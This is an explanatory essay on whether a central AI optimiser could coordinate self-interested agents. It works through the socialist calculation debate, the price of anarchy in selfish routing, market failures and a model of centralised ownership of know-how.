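# Can one central AI coordinate many self-interested agents by computing a single optimum?

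## The proposal and what it requires

A central optimiser is a single AI that collects information about many agents, computes one plan for all of them and issues it. An agent is a person, firm or AI system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of its own aims. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, defines these agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. Such a system takes its aims from someone else, but it still counts as self-interested here if it bargains hard for its principal. Supporters of central optimisation hope that an AI could coordinate agents better than they coordinate themselves. The AI would find the arrangement that scores best for all of them jointly, and the agents would carry it out instead of each working out its own best move. Economists argued over an earlier version, with a planning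 board in place of the AI, in the socialist calculation debate of the 1920s to 1940s.

The question returned in 2025 and 2026, partly because companies began to ship AI agents that deal with outsiders on behalf of many principals. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists services that negotiate a customer's bills, call small businesses for prices and book restaurant tables. The prospect of much more capable AI also led Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, to call for reappraising the best-known argument against central planning, which is that no central planner can gather the knowledge it would need.

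### The optimisation problem

Suppose three firms share a loading dock and must adopt one timetable, X, Y or Z. The table shows what each timetable is worth to each firm, in thousands of dollars.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Firm B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Firm C | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 17 | 12 |

If the aim is the largest total value and the table is accurate, the best timetable is Y. Moving from X to Y costs B $2,000 and C $1,000 but brings A $8,000, so the firms together gain $5,000. Y is also the timetable B and C each like least.

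The general problem has the same shape:

maximise W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)) over all x in F

x is one complete outcome, such as a timetable at the dock or, in a bigger problem, a full account of who does what, when and with which resources. F is the set of feasible outcomes, those that physical limits, available resources and law permit, and n is the number of agents. uᵢ(x) is a number that measures how good outcome x is for agent i, judged by that agent's own aims. For example, firm A's value for timetable Y is 12. W combines the n numbers into one score.

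W and the u terms make up the objective function, the rule that gives each possible outcome a score. In the dock example W is addition, which makes sense because the firms' values are all in dollars. A different W, such as one that scores a timetable by its worst-off firm, could give a different timetable the highest score. The global optimum is the feasible outcome with the highest score when all agents are counted together, though two outcomes can tie. It generally differs from what is best for A alone or for B alone.

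Economists often use a weaker standard that doesn't require W. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. As long as W rises whenever one agent gains and nobody loses, every global optimum is Pareto-efficient, because otherwise some other feasible outcome would help one agent at no one's expense and score higher. But a Pareto-efficient outcome need not be a global optimum. All three dock timetables are Pareto-efficient, since switching from any one to another hurts at least one firm, so the firms can't use efficiency to choose among them. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a polemical blog post, makes the same point about whole economies, which have many Pareto-efficient allocations with very different distributions of wealth.

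### Optimisers, rule-makers and market operators

A central optimiser chooses x itself. It collects the nine numbers, computes Y and tells each firm its hours.

A central rule-maker sets terms, such as a price, an allowance or a target, and lets the agents choose for themselves. At the dock, a landlord might charge extra for the busiest hours and let the firms schedule their own lorries. In *Simulation-Optimization of Systems of Optimizers* (2026), the planner broadcasts a policy, θ, and each agent combines θ with what it knows about its own situation to solve its own problem. The planner may have the same objective function as a central optimiser and optimise it just as thoroughly, but it searches for the best θ, and the outcome is whatever the agents do in response, which can be written x(θ).

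Policies can bring about only some of the outcomes in F, so a rule-maker with perfect knowledge can at most equal an optimiser with perfect knowledge and obedient agents. The rule-maker's advantage is that agents' local knowledge shapes x(θ) without anyone having to disclose it. *Simulation-Optimization of Systems of Optimizers* points out that a planner who chooses every action needs agents to disclose private information. Private information is what an agent knows about its own values, costs or circumstances that others cannot observe. Each row of the dock table starts out as private information.

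A market operator runs the exchange and has no preferred outcome. The textbook example is economist Léon Walras's imagined auctioneer, who calls out prices and, as Streetwise Professor recounts, adjusts them until supply equals demand for every good. In practice, these roles can overlap. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, socialist economists of the 1930s, wanted a planning board to set the prices, so a rule-maker would have used a market's instrument. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes that inside firms, market prices guide some transactions, the parties negotiate others, and management dictates the rest. Economists call any of these arrangements a mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns agents' messages into an outcome and, where the rules allow it, payments.

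### What the proposal needs

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) begins with the case in which central calculation succeeds. If the planner has all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem "is purely one of logic". Hayek then denies that these conditions ever hold for a whole society. Even if they did, they would ensure only a correct calculation. The proposal also requires self-interested agents to supply the inputs and then carry out the result. It needs six things.

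1. Knowledge. The centre has to know which outcomes are feasible and what each agent would gain or lose from them. At the dock that means nine numbers, and it also means that somebody has already thought of timetable Y.

2. Honest reports. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explaining its 2007 economics prize, noted that information about preferences and technologies usually lies scattered among many actors, who may use it to further their own interests. Firm B stands to lose from Y, and it is the only witness to its own row of the table.

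3. Enough communication and computation. The reports have to reach the centre in time and the centre has to search F, which grows explosively: if each of n agents has k options, there are kⁿ joint plans. *Argonaut* (2026), a tool for exploring distributed optimisation, has a mode that finds the global optimum by listing every feasible joint plan. It takes 110 minutes for seven agents with six plans each, which is 279,936 combinations. Brute force is the crudest possible method, so the figure shows how fast the problem grows and sets no limit on what a cleverer solver can do. The same tool's decentralised search finishes within 28 minutes for problems of up to 5,000 agents with up to 40 plans each, though without checking every combination.

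4. An agreed objective. Y wins by addition. B and C would need some reason to accept addition as the rule when it gives twelve of the seventeen thousand dollars to A.

5. Compliance. Agents have to do what the plan assigns them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) separates hidden information, which an agent holds before it takes on a task, from hidden action, which is what it does afterwards while the principal cannot see. B might report its values truthfully and still send its lorries at whatever hour suits it.

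6. Authority. Someone must have the right to bind the agents to the result. A landlord who controls the gate can make all three firms keep to Y. Whether their leases entitle him to do so is another matter.

Removing one of these obstacles does not remove the others. Fernández Salguero (2026) makes this point about earlier proposals to plan an economy by computer in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. Even if the calculation is tractable, people can distort the data, objectives can conflict, innovation keeps changing what is feasible, and nothing in the mathematics determines who controls the system or how it protects rights. His own benchmark, which he criticises at length, illustrates the problem. It compares a simulated planner with simulated markets, and the planner's mean welfare loss in the training worlds is about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of two market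 designs. But the planner reads the matrix of production relationships directly, while the market firms make no use of it, and the code fixes the planner's rights violations at zero. The simulation therefore assumes that the planner already has part of the knowledge it needs and that it respects rights.

The same caution applies to what AI might contribute. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe two ways it could favour centralisation: it turns local know-how into data that can be transferred, and it expands the capacity to process that data. These would be large changes, but they bear on the first and third requirements. They do not settle what the three firms should maximise or oblige them to obey. There is some spillover beyond those two requirements, because a centre that can read a firm's delivery records has less need to take the firm's word for its costs, and one that can watch the gate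 will notice a lorry at the wrong hour.

To be worth having, a central optimiser has to do better than the realistic alternative, but it doesn't have to meet every requirement perfectly. Markets and negotiations also run on partial knowledge and imperfect compliance. Fernández Salguero makes the fair complaint that debates about planning tend to judge one institution by a theorem about its ideal form and the other by its historical failures.

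### Three scales

How many of the requirements are already in place depends heavily on the setting, and arguments about central optimisation often run three settings together.

Most of these requirements are easy to meet in a team of AI agents with one owner. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a natural design, in which a central orchestrator creates the agents, gives each a specialism and coordinates their work. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, call this a single-principal system, because the agents all answer to one person or organisation with the authority to settle any conflict. If one company owned firms A, B and C, most of the difficulty at the dock would disappear, because B's loss and A's gain would appear in the same accounts.

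Honesty and compliance are less secure even here. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that an AI supervisor has the same problem as a human employer when its subordinate agents know things it does not and have conflicting goals. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that today's agents are optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", because machine learning tends to leave their goals opaque.

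A market or network with many owners is different, and the dock is an example. Qian and colleagues describe two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents can both edit the same repository. Alice's agent is fixing a security bug in the authentication code while Bob's agent rewrites the same files to remove duplication. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, and no orchestrator controls both. The agents may overwrite each other's work or, worse, merge it into something that looks plausible but is inconsistent. The conflict has to be settled by mutual agreement, an arbitration policy fixed in advance, or an arbiter both sides accept. A central optimiser could serve as that arbiter, but both sides would still have to accept it, however well it optimises.

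Information is also harder to get at this scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that no individual party may have access to the global state of a system whose agents answer to many users and organisations, and that fully centralised coordination may not be feasible. Tomašev and colleagues would use markets for much of the steering, and consider this compatible with some central oversight. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, also starts from the individual, with AI agents that faithfully represent people and negotiate on their behalf.

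The largest scale is a whole economy, where "central planning" has Hayek's meaning, "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan". The feasible set includes factories nobody has built and products nobody has thought of, and no owner has authority over the agents. In August 2026 the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu suggested that AI could serve a socialist planned economy of a sort that was never remotely realistic "until now". INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), a post by a network that promotes democratic economic planning, reproduces the passage. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) replied within days that some of the information a planner would need does not yet exist, because people discover it only by experiment.

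In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier writes that imagining advanced AI as a "single omniscient brain-God" repeats the central planner's fallacy. He expects a vast population of specialised systems instead, with a personal agent for each individual. He may well be right, but his forecast does not rule out the proposal at smaller scales. People with personal agents could still let a single AI set a port's timetable.

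Writers apply arguments made at one of these scales to another, both from large to small and from small to large. *Economy of Minds* motivates decentralised teams of AI agents with Hayek's claim that no central authority can aggregate a society's knowledge, although a team's owner can often inspect far more of what its members know than a government can learn about its citizens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model one headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a franchise, and discuss the implications for firms, sectors and entire economies. Such steps can be sound, but they need a separate argument that the requirements met in one setting are also met in the other. For example, a headquarters that owns both cafés has a settled objective and the authority to close either café, but a planner for a whole economy starts without such an objective or authority.

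## What a single plan can gain over separate choices

The argument for a single plan is that agents who each choose sensibly can still end up worse off than necessary. The potential gain from a plan is easiest to see if we assume that the centre knows everything relevant and every agent obeys it.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example of what a single plan can gain in 1920. Two roads join the same places, and drivers spread out until both roads are equally troublesome. Yet moving a few carts off the busier road might greatly help the drivers still on it while barely slowing the other road. McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* that Pigou was using the roads to make a point about industries with rising costs. Pigou dropped the example from the next edition of his book, and transport economists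 revived it in the 1950s.

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a version with numbers. One unit of traffic, made up of a great many drivers, must travel between the two places. The first road always takes 1 hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. As long as x is below 1, the second road is faster, so drivers keep moving to it until everyone is on it. Their trip then takes an hour, and nobody can do better by switching back. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

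A central optimiser would choose x to make the average travel time, T, as short as possible:

T(x) = (1 − x)·1 + x·x = 1 − x + x²

The slope of T is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = 1/2. The best plan therefore sends half the drivers down each road, and the average travel time falls from 1 hour to 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still take an hour, and the other half take 30 minutes. No driver is worse off, whereas moving from X to Y at the loading dock hurt two firms. The outcome of the drivers' separate choices was therefore not even Pareto-efficient.

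The waste comes from an externality, a harm or benefit to others that an agent doesn't take into account when choosing. An extra driver on the second road spends x hours there and slows everyone already on it by a combined x hours. The driver counts only the first x of these 2x hours, so drivers keep joining until x = 1, whereas the optimum is at 2x = 1, or x = 1/2.

### The price of anarchy

Drivers average 1 hour when they choose separately and 3/4 of an hour under the plan, a ratio of 4/3. Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy. It is the total travel time (or other quantity to be minimized) at the worst equilibrium, divided by the lowest possible total. A ratio of 4/3 means a perfect plan would cut total travel time by a quarter.

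Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when delays are linear, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. This holds for any number of roads and destinations. Their proof starts from the equilibrium, with total travel time C, and builds up the traffic in two halves.

1. Halve the traffic on every road. With linear delays, this happens to be the best possible routing for half the drivers. Each road carries half the cars at no less than half the delay, so the total is at least C/4.
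2. Add the other half. At this point the full cost of one more driver, including the slowdown for others, equals the travel time at the original equilibrium. The second half therefore adds at least C/2, even if the plan reroutes the first half.

No plan for all the drivers can bring their total travel time below 3C/4. Pigou's roads reach this limit exactly, with the first half of the traffic contributing 1/4 to the total and the second half contributing 1/2.

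Braess's paradox, a second example, reaches the same ratio by adding a road that makes everyone's trip longer. Suppose there are two routes, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 1.5 hours. Then a shortcut that takes no time to drive is added between the two x-stretches. An x-stretch never takes more than an hour, so no driver can lose by using both. All the drivers do so, and each trip now takes 2 hours. A central optimiser would leave the shortcut empty and keep each trip at 1.5 hours.

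The potential gain grows when congestion sets in more sharply. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) gives the general formula. The table applies it to Pigou's roads with a steeper delay on the second road. When drivers choose separately, their trips average 60 minutes in every row.

| Delay on second road (hours) | Share the optimum sends there | Average under the optimum | Price of anarchy |
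|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 45 minutes | 1.333 |
| x² | 58% | 37 minutes | 1.626 |
| x³ | 63% | 32 minutes | 1.896 |
| x⁴ | 67% | 28 minutes | 2.151 |
| x¹⁰ | 79% | 17 minutes | 3.51 |

In the last row, the second road runs freely until it is nearly full, so keeping about a fifth of the drivers off it cuts the trip there from an hour to under six minutes. The ratio grows without limit as the power rises. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) notes that the ratio is also unbounded when delays grow towards infinity as a road approaches capacity.

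Roughgarden found that the advantage of central optimisation can be as great in a simple network as in a large, tangled one. For a given family of delay functions, two parallel roads are usually enough to produce the worst possible ratio. This result assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. When single agents control a sizeable share, as a large freight company might, the worst losses are greater in general networks than on parallel roads. Roughgarden and Tardos also found that, however steeply delays rise with traffic, drivers who choose for themselves never spend more time in total than the best plan would need for twice as much traffic.

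These are worst cases, and the one city-wide estimate here is lower. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used data on the daily trips of thousands of students in Singapore and put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. If this estimate is right, a perfect plan would have saved between 10% and 18% of travel time, which is still a lot in a big city. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) calculates that if Singapore's ratio rose from 4/3 to 2.151, the value for x⁴ in the table, the city would lose about 730,000 working hours a day.

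Such estimates depend on the benchmarks. Real agents may not end up at the equilibrium. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites experiments on Braess's network in which self-interested learning algorithms did significantly better than fully rational drivers would. The optimum depends partly on how someone chooses to compare one driver's lost hour with another's. In a simulation of Zurich with 14,178 trips, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) found that the toll at which traffic was least efficient changed with how the analysts compared different users' costs.

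### Settling on one of several stable outcomes

In the basic road model every equilibrium has the same total travel time, so a centre can't reduce it by choosing among them. Many other problems have several equilibria, some much better than others. Suppose firms B and C must be at the dock at the same time to exchange pallets. Meeting in the morning is worth $1,000 to each, meeting in the evening is worth $600 to each, and missing each other is worth nothing. If they have settled on evenings, neither gains by turning up alone in the morning. If they haven't settled on a time and each tosses a coin to pick one, each gets $400 on average.

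If a centre announces "morning", B and C earn $1,000 each. The centre doesn't have to enforce the plan, because each firm wants to come when the other does. This would hold even if C preferred evenings, as long as C would rather meet in the morning than miss B.

The same feature makes the gain fairly easy to get without a central optimiser. The two firms could phone each other, or a trade association could publish a time. Krier expects personal AI agents to coordinate through shared signals and contracts. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, in which each agent does best by following its signal so long as the others follow theirs, like drivers at a traffic light. A central optimiser adds more when there are thousands of possible arrangements and somebody has to work out which one to announce.

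### Planning activities that are worth more together

Some projects are profitable only in combination. Suppose firm A could build a rail siding and firm B a warehouse, at a cost of $5 million each. Either alone would bring in $3 million, a loss of $2 million, but together they would bring in $14 million, a profit of $4 million. A firm that considers only its own project and takes everything else as given will not build, but a centre that compares combinations of projects will find the profitable pair.

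Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see the main attraction of central planning as the ability to choose compatible actions and enforce them when the value of one decision depends on another. In their model, the case for central ownership gets stronger as assets become worth more under joint direction and less on their own.

A and B could sign a contract, but this becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig borrow a comparison from earlier work on organisations: connecting n agents to a hub takes n links, while connecting every agent directly to every other takes n(n − 1). For 100 agents, that is 100 links compared with 9,900.

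The comparison slightly overstates the hub's advantage, because n(n − 1) counts each direction separately. Counted the same way, a hub that receives reports and sends back instructions uses 2n links. With three firms, both arrangements need six links, but with 100 agents the hub needs 200 and direct connections need 9,900. Few agents need to deal with all the others, however, and a firm with four suppliers needs only four connections. A market operator is also a hub, so the saving does not depend on having a single optimiser. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's point about enforcement is perhaps stronger: a hub can shut a defaulting agent out of the whole network, whereas another agent can withhold only its own assets.

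### When competitive markets are already efficient

Defenders of markets can cite the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, according to which a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. If the theorem applies, a central optimiser can raise its score only by making someone worse off.

The theorem holds only under strong conditions. Firms and households must take prices as given and do the best they can at those prices, and supply must equal demand. There must be a market for everything people care about, including future deliveries and insurance against each risk. Buyers and sellers must know what they are trading. A technical condition is that people always want a little more of something. Finally, nobody's actions may affect others except through prices. Pigou's second road violates this last condition because drivers pay nothing for the delay they cause.

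Effects that work through prices are harmless under these conditions because they cancel out. If one household's shopping pushes up the price of bread, other buyers lose what the sellers gain. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that these effects generally do not cancel out when information is incomplete or markets are missing, which they take to be true of practically every economy.

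In one of their cases, firms hire from a pool of good and bad workers and know only the average quality. Suppose a change in wages draws better workers into the pool. Every employer benefits from the higher average, but no worker considers that benefit when deciding whether to look for a job. A small tax or subsidy that raises average quality therefore does good overall.

Their general test introduces a small tax, t, and has the government compensate every household until it is exactly as well off as before. R is the money left over. Starting from no tax,

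dR/dt = Π − B

Π is the change in firms' profits, and B is the change in what households must spend to stay equally well off. Both count only changes that arise because the tax alters things agents take as given, such as average quality or pollution. If Π is larger than B, a small tax leaves money over after everyone has been compensated. If B is larger, a small subsidy does. Where such effects exist, the outcome is efficient only if they cancel exactly, and there is usually no reason they should. The problem does not shrink in a large economy either, because although each agent has less influence on prices, each price change affects more people.

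This argument is powerful because it doesn't compare markets with an all-knowing planner. Greenwald and Stiglitz reject the older defence that markets are efficient once you count the cost of information. But the improvements they describe come from taxes, subsidies and transfers, so their argument supports a central rule-maker more directly than a central optimiser.

### From a possible gain to an actual one

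A market failure means that some change could make people better off, but not that a given centre can find it. Greenwald and Stiglitz concede that a general corrective policy must account for how demand for each good responds to the prices of the others, and that these figures are seldom available. They also leave out politics, and acknowledge in a footnote that critics may therefore deny that they have shown an improvement to be possible in practice. They argue in defence that one effect sometimes dominates. For instance, knowing how a tax on alcohol changes the accident rate may be enough to judge the tax.

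Critics press both points. Krier describes pervasive market failure as the intellectual basis of modern regulation and replies that regulators lack the local knowledge to correct it. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a corrective tax imposed without the necessary empirical work may itself be inefficient. Markets may also repair some failures. The economist Frank Knight answered Pigou in 1924 by arguing that a private owner of the congested road would charge an efficient price for using it.

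Pigou's roads show how a centre with outdated information can do harm. Suppose engineers improve the second road so that it takes x/2 hours instead of x, and the centre does not find out. Drivers choosing for themselves would see the change, all take the second road, and arrive in 30 minutes, which is now also the optimum. The centre, following its old plan, still sends half of them down the first road, so the average trip takes 37.5 minutes.

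Even with accurate information, the centre would have to enforce the plan. In the original example, the plan puts half the drivers on the first road, which takes an hour, and half on the second, which takes 30 minutes. Any driver on the first road would save almost half an hour by switching, but if they all switch, everyone is back to an hour. The centre could prevent this with a toll on the second road, for example.

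A driver's temptation to leave the plan depends on how the plan shares out the slow stretches. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) gives an example with ten copies of Pigou's roads placed end to end. When drivers choose separately, each trip takes 10 hours. If each driver uses the slow road on just one of the ten stretches, with the detours spread evenly, every trip takes 9.1 hours. A driver who cheated by taking the fast road on every stretch would need 9.0 hours. Drivers willing to accept a route about 1% slower than the fastest could therefore cut their travel time by 9%, although the full optimum would save 25%. With only one pair of roads, the same tolerance saves about 1%.

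## Collecting knowledge that is dispersed, tacit or not yet discovered

The centre needs to know how long each of Pigou's roads takes to travel at each level of traffic in order to plan their use. For a whole economy, it would need to know what every machine, material and hour of work could do in each possible use, and how much people want the results. People have argued since at least 1920 about whether anyone could have that knowledge, and many of the same arguments recur in the current dispute about AI.

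### Mises's railway

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, accepted that socialist planners could find out what consumers want. People would receive coupons for goods and swap the goods they received. If a cigar regularly traded for five cigarettes, the planners could infer demand from that rate. But the community would own all the factories, machines and raw materials, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices.

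Mises asked how such planners could choose the route for a new railway. Suppose two routes would carry the same freight. The first needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and 50,000 hours of work, and the second needs 600 tonnes and 80,000 hours. The first route uses 400 more tonnes of steel and saves 30,000 hours, so it is the better choice only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 75 hours of work. Engineers can't tell whether it is, because that depends on what everyone else could do with the steel and the labour. In a market economy, the builder can compare the routes using the prices of steel and labour. Mises also rejected the socialist proposal to count everything in hours of labour, because that leaves out the scarcity of raw materials and the differences between skilled and unskilled work.

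He made some concessions that matter for AI. A household can manage without prices because one person can survey all of it. An economy that never changed could, in theory, keep the arrangement it inherited from a market. Planners might also work out the value of any machine or material by calculating what people would lose without it. Economists now use a similar number called the shadow price, which is how much the optimum would improve with one more unit of a scarce resource.

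Mises objected that the planners couldn't turn these values into money prices. This seems to me the weaker part of his case, because a central optimiser with a settled objective function already has a common unit, the score. It can divide the shadow price of steel by that of labour to choose the railway. His better argument is that nobody could calculate the values, because a single mind is too weak to survey all the possible uses of so many goods.

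### Lange's planning board

Lange answered in 1936 with his price-setting board, which avoided the survey. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* explains that the government would own the major industries. The board would start with arbitrary prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. Factory managers would take those prices as given, produce as cheaply as possible and expand until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. The board could adjust the price of steel by watching for shortages and surpluses, without knowing how a steelworks operated.

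Lerner stressed that prices lead self-interested people to act in the general interest. Opponents saw this as a concession. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), a critical history from the Austrian school of economics, calls the scheme an about-face, because socialists were now recommending the competition they had set out to abolish. Hayek had a more practical objection, which Jacek Kochanowicz summarises in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, the board's inspectors would have to work out the costs of methods the manager had not used.

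Almost thirty years after his first essay, Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market*. He proposed to put the equations on an electronic computer and "obtain the solution in less than a second". He considered the market an old-fashioned way of computing the same thing. But he admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and his proposal kept a market in consumer goods, partly to check the computer's forecasts. Soviet planners had similar hopes. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov pitched the authorities a nationwide computer network for allocating resources in 1962.

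Even a computer that solves the equations instantly needs someone to supply the numbers beforehand. The board in Lange's earlier scheme instead got them indirectly, from managers' responses to its prices.

### Hayek's shippers and tin users

Hayek asked in 1945 where those numbers would come from. His examples include the shipper who fills half-empty steamers, the estate agent who knows of a temporary opportunity, and anyone who has noticed an idle machine or surplus stock. They know things that are useful for a short time in one place. The statistics that reach a central board omit this knowledge because statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be important to a particular decision.

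He also thought that planners underrated change. In his view, economic problems arise only because things change, and goods keep flowing because people adjust every day. For example, when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in at once.

Prices let people adjust to a change without knowing all the facts behind it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, though most of them never hear about the mine. A central optimiser could learn of the closure as quickly as anyone, but it would also need to know which users could switch to another metal, how soon and at what cost. When the price rises, each user acts on their own part of that knowledge without having to report it.

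Hayek conceded that a single mind with all the data would still use something like prices. It would give each scarce resource a number summarizing its importance, to avoid solving the whole problem again after every small change. Both sides can therefore accept the Cosmos Institute's subtitle, "Even superintelligence needs a price", if such a number, called a shadow price, counts as a price. They disagree about whether a planner can get good numbers without people buying and selling.

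### What more data can change

"The knowledge problem" is at least four problems, though people often speak of it as one. Knowledge is scattered, it changes quickly, some of it is tacit, and some of it doesn't exist until people compete and choose. More data and better models help a great deal with some of these problems and very little with others.

Digital records and machine learning help most with dispersed knowledge. A retailer can now record each item sold at each till, so it doesn't have to group different things together, as the statisticians Hayek described did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that machine learning applied to Walmart's sales data can give distant executives an advantage over the local shopkeeper, even about details such as one customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. But records of what people do only partly reveal how much they value things. If firm B pays $500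 for a slot at the loading dock, the slot is worth at least $500 to B, but it could be worth $6,000. A central AI can narrow the range by observing B's choices at different prices. It can also ask B, but B may have reasons to lie.

Fast-changing knowledge is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. A lorry's tracker can report a breakdown to the centre within seconds, and the centre can search through every available replacement, including ones the waiting customer has never heard of. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone has to act.

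Tacit knowledge, which people use in acting but cannot fully put into words or data, is harder to collect. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* gives the example of a producer who understands the local market after years of experience but couldn't write down the principles. The institute concludes that such knowledge can't reach a central planner. That argument was stronger when a planner could only receive what people wrote down. A machine-learning model can learn from examples instead, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite work that extracts experts' habits from transcripts and recordings of their eye movements. A model trained on enough of the producer's decisions and their results might imitate her well without the principles ever being stated.

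A central AI would still learn only from recorded data. A mechanic may recognise a failing bearing by its smell, but no database contains that smell until someone installs a sensor. The claim that machines cannot capture tacit knowledge is true by definition if "tacit" means whatever no machine can capture. A critic who defines it that way still has to show how much tacit knowledge there is and how much it matters.

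Collecting more data helps least with knowledge that nobody has yet. The Adam Smith Institute points out that people may not know what they would choose until they face the choice, as when someone goes into a shop and comes out with something quite different. Lange himself noted that the television industry created the demand for television sets rather than responding to it. He thought this was a reason to take long-term investment out of the market, because prices reflect what people want now. Someone who believes in market discovery would draw the opposite conclusion and let rival firms find out what people will want.

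AI could help by predicting which new products people will like and suggesting products nobody has considered. A central optimiser could also run trials, but it would pick those that score best under its own model, whereas in a market, someone who thinks the experts are wrong can try her idea if she has money or can persuade one investor. A wise centre might set aside resources for people who disagree with it, but their projects would be outside its plan, so setting aside more would mean planning less.

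### Who should own the oven?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the knowledge problem as a question about ownership. For example, a café oven could belong to either the local manager or the headquarters of a franchise. Two managers and the headquarters first agree on who owns what. Each party then makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds. Each party tends to invest too little because it bears the full cost of its investment but shares the benefit. Ownership affects how much each party invests.

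They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Imagine the three parties arriving in random order, with each receiving what its arrival adds. The managers can't team up without the headquarters. In half of the possible orders a manager arrives before the headquarters, so she adds only what she can make alone. In one-sixth she finds the headquarters there without the other manager, and in one-third she arrives last. Her reward for a little more investment is therefore:

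⅓ × (extra output with everyone) + ⅙ × (extra output with headquarters) + ½ × (extra output alone)

Suppose Hayek is right that the manager's local knowledge can't be transferred, and that the oven is useless without it. If the headquarters owns the oven, a manager on her own has the know-how but no oven, so the last term is zero. If she owns it, she can carry on alone when negotiations fail, so she has more reason to invest. The headquarters' incentives are the same either way, because owning a second oven adds nothing unless the manager who knows how to use it takes part. Local ownership therefore yields more.

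If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the headquarters can own the oven and the know-how together. Two numbers then decide the matter. λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on an investment. α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the return from working with headquarters that a manager could get alone. Call that return v. The term for everyone working together is the same in both cases, which leaves:

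central ownership: λv/6

local ownership: v/6 + αv/2

Central ownership gives the manager a stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. The headquarters' own incentive is also stronger under central ownership, so above that threshold central ownership yields more in total. It may also yield more below the threshold. If a manager can realise 20% of the return alone, joint direction has to raise returns by more than 60% to pass the threshold. If she can realise nothing alone, any gain from joint direction is enough.

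AI may also make local ownership practical where it wasn't before, by giving the cafés the headquarters' knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect centralisation where λ is high and α is low.

They then add a limit on attention. With N local units, of which the headquarters can process only K, the sufficient condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table shows the result for 100 units and α = 0.2.

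| Units the centre can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.04 |
| 25 | 4.82 |
| 50 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1.20 |

Joint direction has to multiply returns by about 2.41 at K = 50, but by just over 1.2 at K = 100. AI that only processes more information could therefore tip the balance towards central ownership.

However, the formula understates the case for a centre with limited capacity, because it assumes that the headquarters takes over all 100 units and that joint work on a unit it can't process gives no extra reason to invest. A sensible headquarters would leave those units with their managers. If it took over only the 50 it could handle, the same comparison of the managers' incentives would favour central ownership of those 50 once λ passed about 1.20. On this reading, limited capacity is a reason to centralise less, but not necessarily to leave everything local.

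Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that λ doesn't depend on how many units the centre directs or which ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. A real business can't use the formula to decide what to do until someone has estimated λ and α for that business.

### Cookies and Walmart

Their most direct evidence comes from Mrs. Fields Cookies. In the 1980s the company built a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 it had a system that generated each store's replenishment orders, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

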